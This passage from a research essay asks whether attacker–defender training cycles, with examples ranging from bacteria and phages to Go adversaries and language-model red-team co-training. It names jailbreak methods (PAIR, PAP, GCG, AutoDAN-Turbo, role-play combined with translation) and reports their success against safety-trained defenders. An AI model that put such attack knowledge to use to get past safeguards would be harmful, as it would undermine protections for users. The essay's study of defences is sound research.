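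Larger samples often look more modular. *Multi-scale structure and geographic drivers of cross-infection within marine bacteria and phages* (Flores, Valverde and Weitz, 2012) analyses a table of 286 marine bacteria and 215 phages. Infections occur in only about 2 per cent of the possible bacteria–phage pairs, and Flores García reports that these infections form 49 modules. Another marine table, with 279 bacteria and 248 phages, was also strongly modular. Its nestedness score was only 0.03, compared with 0.023 for random tables, according to *Resolving the structure of phage–bacteria interactions in the context of natural diversity*.

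Scale alone does not determine the pattern. *Ecological ubiquity and phylogeny drive nestedness in phages–bacteria networks* tested 23 phages on 44 strains from the *Pseudomonas syringae* group. The researchers expected modules because the strains and phages were diverse, but found strong nesting.

Modules can also create matching-pennies blocks that no population could cycle through. If one phage infects only species A and another infects only species B, the four results form a block, but bacteria of species A cannot escape their phage by turning into species B. A block can be part of a loop only if each side can move between its two strategies, and a table of strains collected at one time doesn't show whether they can. A time-shift experiment tracks the moves that the populations actually made.

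### An eavesdropper and a detector that never settle

Noise is hardest to rule out when each side learns from scratch in every round. A recent study of quantum key distribution illustrates this problem by measuring how much the results vary when the opponent stays the same.

Quantum key distribution lets two people create a secret key by exchanging quantum signals. An eavesdropper who measures the signals disturbs them and causes errors. In the BB84 protocol, the two people publicly announce the error rate and normally stop if it reaches about 11 per cent. Intercepting every signal causes errors in about 25 per cent of the bits the two people keep, but an eavesdropper who intercepts only some signals can stay below the limit.

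*No Convergence in Learned Eavesdropping–Detection Dynamics for BB84 Quantum Key Distribution* (Bagunu, 2026) simulates a contest between two programs that learn from rewards. The eavesdropper decides when to intercept a signal, and the detector chooses an error limit between 8 and 12 per cent. Half of the detector's training sessions contain no eavesdropper, so it loses reward if it raises too many false alarms. In each round, the detector trains against a frozen eavesdropper, then a fresh eavesdropper trains against the frozen detector. Each training run lasts 10,000 sessions.

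Bagunu repeated the contest with three learning rules and with background error rates of 1, 3 and 5 per cent. At 5 per cent, the background errors alone pushed most attacks over the limit, and the learned detector did no better than a fixed one. To find out whether the other settings were converging slowly, Bagunu extended five settings to 20 rounds, with five random seeds each.

The swings in the table below are standard deviations, in percentage points, of the share of sessions in which the detector caught the fresh eavesdropper. The last column shows the same measure for five eavesdroppers trained against one frozen detector.

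| Background errors and learning rule | Swing, rounds 1–10 | Swing, rounds 11–20 | Lag-one autocorrelation | Spread against a frozen detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, Q-learning | 13.4 | 15.8 | −0.02 | 38.6 |
| 1%, double Q-learning | 30.7 | 30.9 | −0.16 | 23.6 |
| 3%, Q-learning | 26.5 | 26.6 | −0.27 | 25.4 |
| 3%, SARSA | 18.4 | 17.5 | −0.33 | 8.3 |
| 3%, double Q-learning | 27.5 | 27.0 | −0.32 | 35.5 |

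If the two sides were approaching a stable outcome, the swings would shrink. They did not shrink much in any setting, and at 3 per cent they averaged about 24 points in both halves. This supports Bagunu's claim that the contest did not converge within 20 rounds.

Establishing a regular cycle would require more evidence. Lag-one autocorrelation is positive when high values tend to precede other high values, and negative when they tend to precede low ones. Over 20 rounds, it is −0.95 for a detection rate that strictly alternates between high and low, and averages about −0.05 for independent random values. At 3 per cent background errors, the measured autocorrelations were more than two standard errors below −0.05, so a good round for the detector tended to precede a worse one. But they were far from the value for strict alternation, and at 1 per cent they were consistent with chance. The detection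 rate also reversed direction about as often as independent values would.

In the frozen-opponent control, retraining the eavesdropper against an unchanged detector produced spreads of 8 to 39 points, roughly as large as the swings between rounds. In a similar control, Bagunu retrained the detector against a single frozen eavesdropper, which changed 19 to 60 per cent of the detector's relevant decisions, compared with 18 to 39 per cent from one round to the next. Much of the movement can therefore be explained without a change of opponent, so Bagunu describes the result as fluctuation rather than a regular cycle.

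The match is closer in some settings than in others. With SARSA at 3 per cent, the swings are about 18 points and the frozen spread is 8.3 points, which accounts for only about a fifth of their variance. This setting also has the most negative autocorrelation, so it is the best candidate for a real reaction between the two sides, although an estimate from five eavesdroppers is imprecise. With Q-learning at 1 per cent, the frozen spread is more than twice the swing it should explain, which suggests that one detector and five eavesdroppers are too small a sample.

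That setting also shows how misleading a single training run can be. The detector caught the five eavesdroppers in 22.9 per cent of sessions on average, with a spread of 38.6 points. It must therefore have caught at least one of them in three-quarters or more of its sessions, while the other four escaped at least nine times in ten on average. If only the eavesdropper caught most often had been trained, the detector would have looked secure. A developer should therefore train several attackers and judge the detector by how it does against the most successful one.

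Bagunu's preferred explanation for the pattern at 3 per cent is that whichever side adapts last has an advantage, because both respond to the same public error rate. But every detection rate in the series was measured just after the eavesdropper adapted, so this advantage cannot by itself make one round differ from the next. Some effect would have to carry over between rounds, such as an unusually strong detector leading to a specialised attack that then misleads the next detector.

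The detection rate can also miss a loop. In the three-by-three table that cycled, exploitability never changes. Bagunu counts a run as settled if the detection rate varies by less than 5 points over the last three rounds, so a perfect loop would also count as settled. Fluctuating exploitability is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a loop. The study compares only strategies from adjacent rounds, so it doesn't show whether an eavesdropper from round 3 would have succeeded again in round 12.

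### A procedure for finding loops

A training run can provide the evidence needed to tell a climb, a loop and noise apart if its developers plan for this from the start.

1. **Save both sides after every round.** Keep the random seeds and training settings too, so that it is possible to restart the contest from any point. Several independent runs are better than one long one, because a return that happens once may be luck.

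2. **Play every saved attacker against every saved defender.** This need not be expensive. In Bagunu's study, a 20-round contest takes about 400,000 training sessions. A 20-by-20 cross-play table with 100 sessions per cell would take 40,000 more and estimate each success rate with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points.

3. **Retrain against frozen opponents.** Choose several defenders from early, middle and late rounds, and train several new attackers against each, then do the same with the roles reversed. Compare how the new attackers do against all the saved defenders, as two attacks with the same success rate against one defender may be quite different. If attackers trained against the same defender differ as much as attackers from different rounds, there is little evidence that the changing opponent drives the changes.

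4. **Test for recurrence.** Look for attacks that worked, stopped working and later worked again, and for defences that did the same. To see whether chance could explain a peak at a particular gap between rounds, leave out the pairs that trained against each other, shuffle the order of the rounds many times and count how often an equally high peak appears. For irregular loops, check whether the same kinds of strategy return in the same order. Then confirm the most convincing matching-pennies block with new trials.

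A return in the cross-play table may still be due to chance. One way to check is to restart training from a round just before the suspected loop, using several new seeds. If most of the new runs pass through the same kinds of attack and defence in the same order, the two sides are responding to each other in a repeatable way. If the new runs follow different paths, the original return was probably noise, even if the payoff table contains a cycle that another training method could follow.

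## Have cycles been found among trained attackers and defenders?

To show a closed loop between attacks and defences, a study must test two attacks against the same two defences, which gives four results. Most studies of trained attackers and defenders report only some of these match-ups, usually the newest attack against the newest defence. The clearest loops come from games and robots, where the remaining match-ups are easy to run.

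### The adversary that beats KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, an open-source Go program that plays better than any human. The adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It wins by steering the game into a rare kind of position that KataGo misjudges, but it is not good at Go, and amateurs who play normally beat it.

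Adding a professional player gives a familiar pattern.

| | Against KataGo | Against a weak amateur |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | wins | loses |
| Professional | loses | wins |

This is a matching-pennies block. None of its four cells is in serious doubt, but the evidence for them is uneven. The Go researchers measured the adversary's win rate against KataGo over many games. The adversary's losses to amateurs rest on far fewer games, and the professional's two results are inferred from the well-known strengths of Go programs, professionals and amateurs.

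The payoffs therefore contain a cycle, but no training process has gone around it. A developer whose program loses to the adversary would not replace that program with a weak amateur. The developer would benefit more from knowing whether KataGo can learn to beat the adversary without getting weaker against other opponents.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They studied three defences and trained new adversaries against each.

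| Defence | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-made positions that resemble the attack | 91% |
| Nine rounds of alternating training against new adversaries | 81% |
| A new program with a different type of neural network | 78% |

Some of the defences stopped the attacks that were already known, but none stopped an adversary trained afresh. Tseng and colleagues also found that most of the reliable new attacks were variants of one broad class. (They call these "cyclic" attacks because the stones involved form a ring on the board. The name has nothing to do with cycles of strategies.)

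Whether old attacks came back depends on how finely we classify them. If every attack in the class counts as the same attack, the attacker barely changed strategy and the defender never found a general defence against it. If each variant counts separately, the attacker kept finding new ones. Neither is a cycle, which would require an adversary that a defence had stopped to start winning again after a later round of training. The published result suggests otherwise, since defences that worked at all worked against the older attacks. The nine rounds are therefore evidence that a new weakness appeared after each fix.

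The case also shows why labels are a poor test of recurrence. An observer who labelled the attack in every round a "ring attack" would see the same strategy keep returning, although each adversary may have been useless against the defender that the next one beat. Replaying the saved adversaries avoids this problem.

### Simulated wrestlers and runners

Gleave had earlier trained adversaries against simulated robots with Dennis and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies: Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They used four two-player contests between robots with limbs, including sumo wrestling and a penalty kick. The victims had learned by playing against copies of themselves. Gleave and colleagues stopped the victims from learning further and trained a new opponent against each, using less than 3 per cent of the victims' training time.

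The clearest results came from You Shall Not Pass, a contest in which a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The adversarial blocker learned to fall to the ground in an unusual posture rather than stand in the way, and the runner, apparently confused by what it observed, fell over too.

To test this explanation, Gleave and colleagues masked the runner's view of the blocker, so that the runner always received the blocker's typical starting position instead of its actual one. Masking removes useful information, so it should hurt the runner against an ordinary blocker. It should also protect the runner from a blocker that wins only by influencing what the runner sees. The entries here are the percentages of games the blocker won.

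| | Normal runner | Masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blocker | 47 | 78 |
| Adversarial blocker | 86 | 1 |

The results contain all four improving replies needed for a cycle. The adversarial blocker does better than the ordinary one against the normal runner. The masked runner almost always beats the adversarial blocker, but the ordinary blocker beats the masked runner most of the time. Against the ordinary blocker, the normal runner does better than the masked one, which completes the loop. In the notation used earlier for two-by-two blocks, the interaction e is 29 points, while the attack and defence effects are 9.5 and 13.5 points. The loop therefore holds by a wide margin, with the smallest of the four gains at 31 points.

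Gleave and colleagues concluded that a game can contain non-transitive relationships even when it seems that better players simply beat worse ones. They saw the same tendency in their other contests, though less clearly.

This is a loop in the payoffs among fixed players. Gleave and colleagues made the masked runner by hand to test an explanation; it was not the product of a training procedure. When they trained the runner further against the adversarial blocker, it learned to beat that blocker, but a second attack produced a new blocker that won differently, by tripping the runner. As in Go, training a defence led to a new attack, and the loop appeared only when the researchers deliberately built the defender that completed it.

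### Predators and prey that rediscover old tricks

The best-known evidence of loops in training itself is older. Nolfi and Floreano (1998), in *Coevolving Predator and Prey Robots*, evolved the controllers of two small wheeled robots. The predator had a camera, and the prey could move faster. Each new generation was made up of slightly altered copies of the controllers that had been best at catching the prey or escaping the predator.

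Nolfi and Floreano found that predator and prey populations could return to the same strategies over and over. They explain this with two strategies on each side. The first predator strategy catches the first kind of prey but not the second, and the second predator strategy catches the second kind but not the first. This is a matching-pennies block, and evolution can cycle through it because each population can change from one of its strategies to the other.

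Here, strategies recurred during training, which neither the Go games nor the simulated runners showed. But the evidence is less exact than the table for the runners, because the four-strategy diagram is a simplified explanation of behaviour that Nolfi and Floreano observed over many generations, not a set of four measured win rates. Different controllers can also produce similar-looking behaviour, so when a way of moving reappears, the old match-ups may not all have the same results as before.

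Nolfi and Floreano give another reason why selection may keep such cycles going. A general strategy that works against many opponents can be complicated and hard to find. If opponents change often, a robot may do better with a simple strategy that works against the current opponent and that a few mutations can turn into a different one. Its offspring then adapt quickly to the next change. In this case, evolution improves the ability to switch between specialised strategies instead of producing a general one.

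In later experiments with the same kind of robots, progress lasted longer. Simione and Nolfi used a method that rejects a change if it helps only against current opponents and makes the robot worse against others. Their predators and prey kept improving over many generations, and some developed more elaborate behaviour. In *Global Progress in Competitive Co-evolution* (2025), Nolfi and Pagliuca compared four methods, some of which test each new robot against an archive of opponents. All four produced long-term progress, although at different rates and with different numbers of setbacks.

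The 1998 loop between predators and prey depended on the training procedure as well as on the payoffs. A different procedure made them improve for much longer in a similar contest, so endless cycling was not inevitable.

### Is red teaming a spinning top?

Red teaming is the search for inputs that make a language model misbehave. Developers increasingly train one model to find these inputs, and sometimes train the target to resist at the same time. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, treat this as a game in which a red team and a blue team exchange several rounds of dialogue. They report that the game's geometry matches the spinning-top hypothesis, with many strategies of middling strength that beat one another in cycles.

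Ma and colleagues offer this result as a reason to train a population of red-team models. A single model trained against a fixed target tends to repeat the same kinds of attack. In an example they take from earlier work, 54.7 per cent of such a model's attacks were about stealing and another 23.1 per cent were about killing. Their own method stores many red-team and blue-team strategies and looks for an equilibrium mixture of them.

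The evidence for the spinning top is the spread of payoffs in successive rounds of training, measured with models of about 3 billion parameters. But a spread that is wide in the middle and narrow at the ends can appear without any cycles. For example, a single rating for each model could determine every result, as in Elo, with no interaction between attacker and defender, and each round could include two attackers whose ratings differ by 2 units of log-odds.

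| Average position of the attackers | Success of the weaker one | Success of the stronger one | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far ahead of the defender (+3) | 88% | 98% | 10 points |
| Level with the defender (0) | 27% | 73% | 46 points |
| Far behind the defender (−3) | 2% | 12% | 10 points |

The difference in strength is the same in every row. The spread is widest in the middle only because success rates cannot go below 0 or above 100 per cent. As a defender improves from helpless to nearly secure, the spread in its payoffs will widen and then narrow, even if the attackers have a perfect ranking.

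Nash clustering, by contrast, requires the result of every strategy against every other. Applying it to red teaming would mean playing every saved attacker against every saved defender, then pairing attackers with defenders to form players that take both roles. Even then, models saved during a single training run would not be a fair sample of all possible strategies. Checking the original cross-play table for matching-pennies blocks would be more direct.

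The spread of payoffs therefore doesn't show whether red teaming contains cycles. A population may still be worth training, because repetitive attacks leave parts of the target untested whether or not the game is cyclic.

### Two proofs that leave no room for a loop

In the co-training studies of 2025 and 2026, an attacker rewrites harmful requests to get them past a defender, and a judge model scores the defender's answers. Two of these studies include mathematical arguments about where training should end.

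In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) let the defender see the attacker's prompt before answering, and look for an equilibrium in which the defender gives the best possible answer to every prompt. They prove that if a safe refusal is always available, every answer the defender gives in such an equilibrium is safe. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) show that the defender's problem separates into one problem per prompt, and that its solution does not depend on the attacker.

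If so, one defence is best against every attacker, and alternating best responses should stop as soon as the defender finds it. This argument against a loop assumes that the defender can choose its answer to each prompt separately. A neural network cannot do this, because training it on one prompt changes its answers to others. Training only on the latest attacks also does nothing to preserve good answers to prompts that the attacker has stopped using.

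In both studies, the attacker also rewrites harmless requests to trick the defender into refusing them. The right answer then depends on the original request, which the defender does not see. If the same wording could come from a harmful or a harmless request, the best answer depends on how often the attacker uses it for each, so the best defence is no longer independent of the attack. Both studies try to prevent this, for example by having a judge reject rewrites that change the original meaning. The proofs describe an ideal defender, so experiments are needed to determine whether trained defenders cycle.

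### Replaying attackers from different stages

MAGIC comes closest to the experiment we need. Wen and colleagues had attackers from different stages of training rewrite 320 harmful requests, then tested the rewrites on defenders from different stages. The attacker improved early on, and the defender adapted quickly. Later attackers had more and more trouble finding better attacks, which Wen and colleagues interpret as the game settling into an equilibrium.

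In a cycle, early attackers would lose to middle defenders and then succeed again against later ones. Wen and colleagues report no such recovery, which is evidence against a cycle among the stages they saved. It is weaker evidence for an equilibrium, because training can also stop changing when a better attack exists but the attacker cannot find it. They acknowledge that the attacker's exploration depends heavily on its initial training and capacity.

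Their tests with outside attacks support the second explanation. AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated method that builds its own collection of strategies, succeeded 55 per cent of the time against the final 7-billion-parameter defender, down from 75 per cent before the training. A defender may still be highly exploitable even when its own attacker can no longer improve against it.

The MAGIC attacker also combined familiar techniques in ways that its initial training data had not contained, such as using a role-play framing together with a translation. These look like new attacks rather than old ones returning, but a combination could succeed because one of its techniques has become effective again. Only replaying each technique separately against each defender would show whether this had happened.

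### What three rounds can show

In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds of attack and defence on an 8-billion-parameter model. They tested each defender against five outside attack methods on two sets of 100 harmful requests. Their score runs from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a specific, convincing harmful answer.

| Defender | Average score of the outside attacks | Fall from the previous defender |
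|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.479 | – |
| After round 1 | 0.272 | 0.207 |
| After round 2 | 0.162 | 0.110 |
| After round 3 | 0.115 | 0.047 |

Markasserithodi and colleagues read the shrinking gains as a sign that the game is converging, but the gains must eventually shrink because the score can't fall below zero. A defender that removed a steady 40 per cent of the remaining harm each round would score 0.287, 0.172 and 0.103, so its gains would shrink too. The actual defenders removed 43, 40 and 29 per cent. Only the last figure suggests a slowdown, and one round is not enough to establish a trend.

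The attacker's results do not clearly show convergence either. Its raw success rate was still climbing in the third round, having risen from 51 to 62 and then 76 per cent. Its score, which also reflects the quality of the harmful answers, had nearly levelled off by then, falling from 0.47 to 0.24 and then 0.22.

The defender's scores on all ten combinations of outside attack and request set fell from round 1 to round 2, and again in round 3. If the defender had returned to an earlier state, it would have gotten its old scores back. So as far as these tests can detect, it was moving away from its earlier versions, and no loop closed within three rounds. Three rounds can't rule out a longer loop, which may look exactly like steady improvement until it closes.

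These results also do not rule out that one of CHASE's own attacks could work again. Each new defender trained on the successful attacks of its own round, and Markasserithodi and colleagues did not replay the round 1 attacker against the defenders of rounds 2 and 3. Those defenders could have lost resistance to that attacker while gaining resistance to the outside methods. Training also did not help everywhere. On one request set, prompts translated into less common languages scored 0.040 against the original model, 0.115 after round 1, and 0.104 after round 3.

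### Rewards that settle

Some studies track only how each side does against its current opponent. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) switched between training the attacker and the defender every ten steps. They used GRPO, a learning method that samples several outputs for the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Both sides' rewards fluctuated at first and settled after around 500 steps, or about 50 turns.

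Ten steps are too few for either side to finish adapting, so this is not a loop of complete best responses. Rewards can also settle without the defender having become secure. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the attacker increasingly relied on a narrow set of framings, and two methods meant to keep its outputs varied did not solve the problem. A loop needs at least two kinds of attack, so an attacker with only one cannot take part in it, but the defender then learns to stop only that kind. In a collection of jailbreak prompts written by people, 24 per cent still worked on their best defender, compared with 39 per cent on the original model.

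Learning can also stall because GRPO compares outputs with each other, so a prompt on which every attempt gets the same score provides no training signal. If an attack always succeeds, the defender never sees a better answer to imitate. CHASE ran into this problem and added a second stage in which the defender trains on its own occasional refusals and on refusals written by another model. In theory, a defender playing best responses has the strongest incentive to change when it faces a perfect attack, but a defender trained this way may not change at all, and the two sides can get stuck at a point that is not an equilibrium.

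Fluctuating rewards are equally ambiguous evidence of cycles. Paulus and colleagues got erratic rewards with GRPO but stable curves with a method that compares pairs of answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues later trained stably with GRPO using a different set-up, also with a 7-billion-parameter defender from the same family. Because the contest was much the same in both studies, the instability probably came more from the training recipe than from cycles in the payoffs.

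Results also vary a good deal between repeated runs. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their full recipe with three random seeds and stopped after 300 steps. On one set of adversarial prompts, the average success rate was 21.8 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points between seeds. When the two sides alternated after every step instead of every ten, the average was 22.9 per cent and the standard deviation was 6.6 points. If a defender got 5 points worse between two rounds, that would therefore not be good evidence that it had returned to an earlier state.

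Paulus and colleagues updated the attacker and defender at the same time instead of in turns. They tested their final attacker against three versions of a 7-billion-parameter defender, with ten attempts per request. At least one attempt succeeded on 56 per cent of requests against the original model, 41 per cent against a defender trained with an earlier method called Self-RedTeam, and 11 per cent against the final defender, which had trained alongside the attacker. Overall improvement by the defender could explain the drop from 56 to 11 per cent in their cross-play table, but so could a cycle. Distinguishing between the two would require testing earlier attackers against the final defender.

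Their other experiments suggest that a model's opponents in training matter. When the attacker learned only to produce prompts in the right format, 16.6 per cent of one set of adversarial prompts succeeded against the final defender, compared with 8.5 per cent when the attacker kept learning. The figure rose to 49.5 per cent when the models generated their training examples with their latest weights instead of a running average of recent ones. Paulus and colleagues suggest that training on the latest weights makes a model overfit to recent changes. The increase would fit a defender that keeps adapting to its latest opponent, but ordinary instability would have the same effect.

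*AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these studies, extends co-training to models that use external tools. The attacker writes whole tasks, including the tools' descriptions and outputs. The defender gets separate rewards for staying safe and for finishing the legitimate part of the task. Both sides improved during training, and the attacker's gains carried over to much larger target models, which is good evidence that the attacker learned something more general than the weaknesses of its latest opponent. However, an average improvement can still hide individual attacks that stop working and later work again.

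*Active Attacks* (2025) describes a procedure that should reveal a new weakness after each fix. The trainer regularly fine-tunes the target on the attacks found so far, which reduces the reward for those attacks, so the attacker has to look for different ones. In cross-attack tests against the previous leading method, this raised the success rate from 0.07 to 31.28 per cent. The procedure produces steady progress rather than a cycle only if the old weaknesses stay fixed. If the target lost its resistance to the first attacks, the attacker could earn its reward by going back to them.

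### A loop in the published results

None of the language-model studies reports a closed loop, but one of them published four results that together form one. Markasserithodi and colleagues wanted to know whether CHASE's attacks were better training material than others, so they trained a second defender the same way on attacks from PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites a prompt after seeing the target's refusals. They tested both defenders on the same five outside attack methods. The next table gives the scores for PAIR and PAP, a method based on persuasion techniques, on one of the two request sets.

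| | Defender trained on PAIR's attacks | Defender trained on CHASE's attacks (round 1) |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.195 | 0.565 |
| PAP | 0.593 | 0.298 |

PAP is the better attack against the defender trained on PAIR's attacks, and PAIR is the better attack against the defender trained on CHASE's attacks. The PAIR-trained defender is better against PAIR, and the CHASE-trained defender is better against PAP. The best responses therefore form a cycle, as in matching pennies. The smallest of the four gaps is 0.27, and with 100 requests for each pairing of attack and defender, the standard error of a difference is at most about 0.07, so sampling error is an unlikely explanation. The same pattern appears on the other request set, and on both sets if we replace PAP with either of two other methods.

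Markasserithodi and colleagues present these figures as evidence that CHASE's attacks lead to broader protection. On average they do, but the averages don't show the cycle. A developer who compared the defenders only on PAIR would choose the first, then switch to the second after comparing them only on PAP.

As with the simulated runners, the loop is in the payoffs, and nobody trained a defender that switched from one column to the other and back. Each column also comes from one trained model, so another run might give different scores. The loop may weaken with more training. By round 3, CHASE's defender had cut PAIR's score on this request set to 0.278, only 0.08 higher than PAIR's score against the defender trained specifically on its attacks. A gap of that size could easily be due to chance, although the gap on the other set was 0.14, which is harder to attribute to chance.

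Other published tables show that such a block can easily appear by chance, or not appear at all. In the results of Paulus and colleagues, their newer defender and the one from Self-RedTeam seem to form a loop with PAIR and GCG, a method that searches for meaningless strings of characters. PAIR succeeded on 37.2 per cent of requests against Self-RedTeam and 7.2 per cent against the newer defender, while GCG succeeded on 23.4 and 25.3 per cent. But the loop depends on GCG doing better against the newer defender, and it did so by only 6 requests out of 320. With a second family of models, GCG did better against Self-RedTeam, and the loop disappeared.

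MAGIC's table of outside attacks contains no cycle that training would follow. The table covers five versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model and five automated attack methods. MAGIC's defender was the hardest version to beat with every method, and AutoDAN-Turbo was the most successful method against every version. Both sides therefore have a best strategy, and alternating best responses would stop at that pair, even though the attacker still succeeds 55 per cent of the time.

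### Which cases close a loop?

| Case | Match-ups measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, its adversary and human players | One at length, the rest from few games or general knowledge | Closed loop in the payoffs |
| Defences for KataGo | New adversaries against each defence | New weakness after each fix |
| Simulated runners and blockers | All four | Closed loop in the payoffs |
| Predator and prey robots | Behaviour over many generations | Strategies recur in training |
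| Two defenders tested by Markasserithodi and colleagues | All four | Closed loop in the payoffs |
| The three rounds of CHASE | Each defender against outside attacks | No return within three rounds |
| Wen and colleagues | Attackers and defenders from different stages | No return reported |
| *Active Attacks* | Attacks on a repeatedly fine-tuned target | New weakness after each fix |
| Ma and colleagues | Spread of payoffs by round | Cannot say |
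| Paulus and colleagues | Final attacker against original and final defenders | Cannot say |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Rewards against current opponents | Cannot say |
| Wang and colleagues | Average improvement of both sides | Cannot say |

Only the predator and prey robots show both a plausible cycle in the payoffs and training that followed that cycle. For language models, the missing comparisons would take little compute relative to training. CHASE produced three attackers and, counting the original model, four defenders. Testing all twelve pairs on its 200 test requests would take 2,400 attempts and would show whether the first attacker became effective again against a later defender.

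## How many past opponents must be remembered to leave a cycle?

A defender that trains only against the latest attack can lose its resistance to earlier ones. The usual remedy is to store a set of earlier opponents, called a population, and train each new defence against all of them. The population size needed depends on the game, which we can show by adding one defence to the three-by-three table in the first section.

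### A defence that is never the best reply to one attack

The new defence, d4, concedes 35 per cent to every attack.

| | d1 | d2 | d3 | d4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 90 | 50 | 10 | 35 |
| a2 | 10 | 90 | 50 | 35 |
| a3 | 50 | 10 | 90 | 35 |

The value of the game falls from 50 to 35, and d4 has an exploitability of 0. A defender who could see the whole table would choose d4, but one who sees only some of the attacks may not. The next table shows this by giving the average success rate of the stored attacks when the defender weights them equally.

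| Attacks stored | d1 | d2 | d3 | d4 | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 90 | 50 | 10 | 35 | d3 |
| a1, a3 | 70 | 30 | 50 | 35 | d2 |
| a1, a3, a2 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 35 | d4 |

The same holds for any other single attack or pair. Each single attack has an old defence that concedes only 10 per cent to it, and each equal mix of two attacks has one that concedes only 30 per cent. A defender who remembers the last two attacks therefore gives the same replies as one who remembers only the latest, and both loop forever. A defender who remembers all three attacks reaches d4 after one lap. All attacks then do equally well, so the loop stops.

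The defender must remember three attacks because of how much d4 concedes. If d4 conceded less than 10 per cent, it would be the best response to any single attack. Between 10 and 30 per cent, the defender would need to remember two attacks, and between 30 and 50 per cent, all three. Above 50 per cent, the defender would not choose d4 even if it remembered all three.

The three attacks also have to be different. Suppose the defender stores the attacks from the last three rounds, and the attacker repeats its latest attack whenever all attacks do equally well. After the defender reaches d4, the repeated attack replaces an older one in the store. The defender then returns to a specialised defence, which the attacker beats 90 per cent of the time. From then on, the defender uses d4 only in every second round.

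A defender who remembers every past attack can still be stuck in the cycle if they weight recent attacks too heavily. If our defender doubled the weight with each round, as Kim and Lee did, the three attacks would have weights of about 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 from newest to oldest. The best specialised defence concedes 32.9 per cent to that mix, which is less than 35 per cent, so the cycle never ends. Conversely, well-chosen weights can make up for a missing attack. With one third of the weight on a1 and two thirds on a2, d4 is already the best response.

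### How large a population guarantees progress

Czarnecki and colleagues prove two general results about population size in symmetric games. The first is about layered games, the simplest kind of spinning top, in which each layer beats all the layers below it. The learner keeps a fixed-size population and repeatedly replaces one member with a new strategy that beats every current member.

The new strategy must come from the same layer as the population's strongest member or a higher one, because a strategy from a lower layer would lose to that member. Once the population contains the whole layer, no strategy in that layer can beat every member, so the next strategy must come from a higher one. If the population is already above the widest layer, it is therefore large enough when it is as large as the strongest layer it has reached. A population that starts below the widest layer needs to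 be as large as that layer.

This size is sufficient but not always necessary. For a layer of rock, paper and scissors, the theorem gives a size of three, but two members would be enough because no strategy in the layer beats both rock and paper.

Few games have such tidy layers, so the second result relies on Nash clusters, the groups of strategies used in successive equilibria. If the population contains a full cluster, any new strategy that beats every member of the population belongs to a stronger cluster, because a cluster can at least break even against its own members and weaker clusters.

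The learner still has to find such a strategy, and sometimes none exists. Suppose A, B and C form a cycle, and so do D, E and F. A loses to D, B loses to E and C loses to F, but each of A, B and C beats the other two strategies in the second cycle. The first cycle is stronger, but no strategy beats all of D, E and F, so a learner that must beat every member of that population gets stuck in the weaker cycle. A learner that only has to beat the population on average could choose A, which wins two of its three games.

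Larger populations also help because wins against several opponents are better evidence of strength than a win against one, which may come from a lucky match-up. The random model described earlier, which adds an independent random term to each difference in strength, illustrates this. Czarnecki and colleagues claim that in this model the expected strength of a population of any size rises at every step. Their proof wrongly assumes that the random terms average zero even for strategies chosen because they won.

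Suppose that strengths and random terms have the same standard deviation before the payoffs combine them, as in their simulations, and that every stored opponent is two standard deviations stronger than average. We pick a newcomer at random from the strategies that beat every stored opponent. With one stored opponent, the newcomer averages about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so the population gets weaker. With two, the average is about 2.1, and with three, about 2.4.

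### The critical size in sampled games

Czarnecki and colleagues also used the tables of sampled players they had built for each game to test the effect of population size. They started with the weakest players in the table. At each step they replaced the oldest member with the weakest player that beat the current population on average. They chose the weakest to offset the sample's bias towards strong players. This choice also makes the test demanding, because a learner that found stronger replies might need a smaller population.

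Small populations cycled in every game of skill. Larger ones reached stronger play before cycling. Above a critical size, training converged to the best strategies in almost all the experiments. The theorems only partly explain this result, because they require each new strategy to beat every member of the population, while the experiments required only a positive average score against them.

Two artificial games behaved differently. In the Elo game, where one rating determines every result, a population of one was enough. In the disc game, training cycled at every population size. This happens because the result is linear in the opponent's position, so a player's average result against a population equals its result against a single opponent at the population's average position. Adding members therefore only moves this imaginary opponent around the disc. Unless it is exactly at the centre,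 half the disc beats it, and none of those replies is stronger overall than the players it replaces.

Sanjaya and colleagues ran a similar procedure on their tables of human chess and found the same sudden improvement once the population was large enough. But each strategy was a band of ratings, so the critical size may be a poor guide to how many styles an individual player would have to remember.

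### Why the size is unknown in advance

To use the theorem for layered games, a developer must know the size of the widest layer. Czarnecki and colleagues point out that there is no simple way to find it without searching the whole game tree, and anyone who could do that could solve the game directly, without a population. When attacks and defences are trained, there is also no list of all the attacks. In the example with d4, a defender who has met only a1 and a3 cannot tell that a third attack is missing.

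A developer can enlarge the population of remembered opponents until old attacks no longer become effective again, but that size is only provisional because a longer cycle may not have completed yet.

Another option is to store every past strategy, as the double oracle algorithm does for both sides. In each round, it finds an equilibrium between the stored attacks and defences, computes each side's best response to the other's mixture, and stores both responses. If the game has finitely many strategies, the algorithm eventually finds an equilibrium of the full game. Zhang and Sandholm (2024) report in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* that it usually needs only tens or hundreds of rounds in practice, even in very large games, but they prove that it can need exponentially many.

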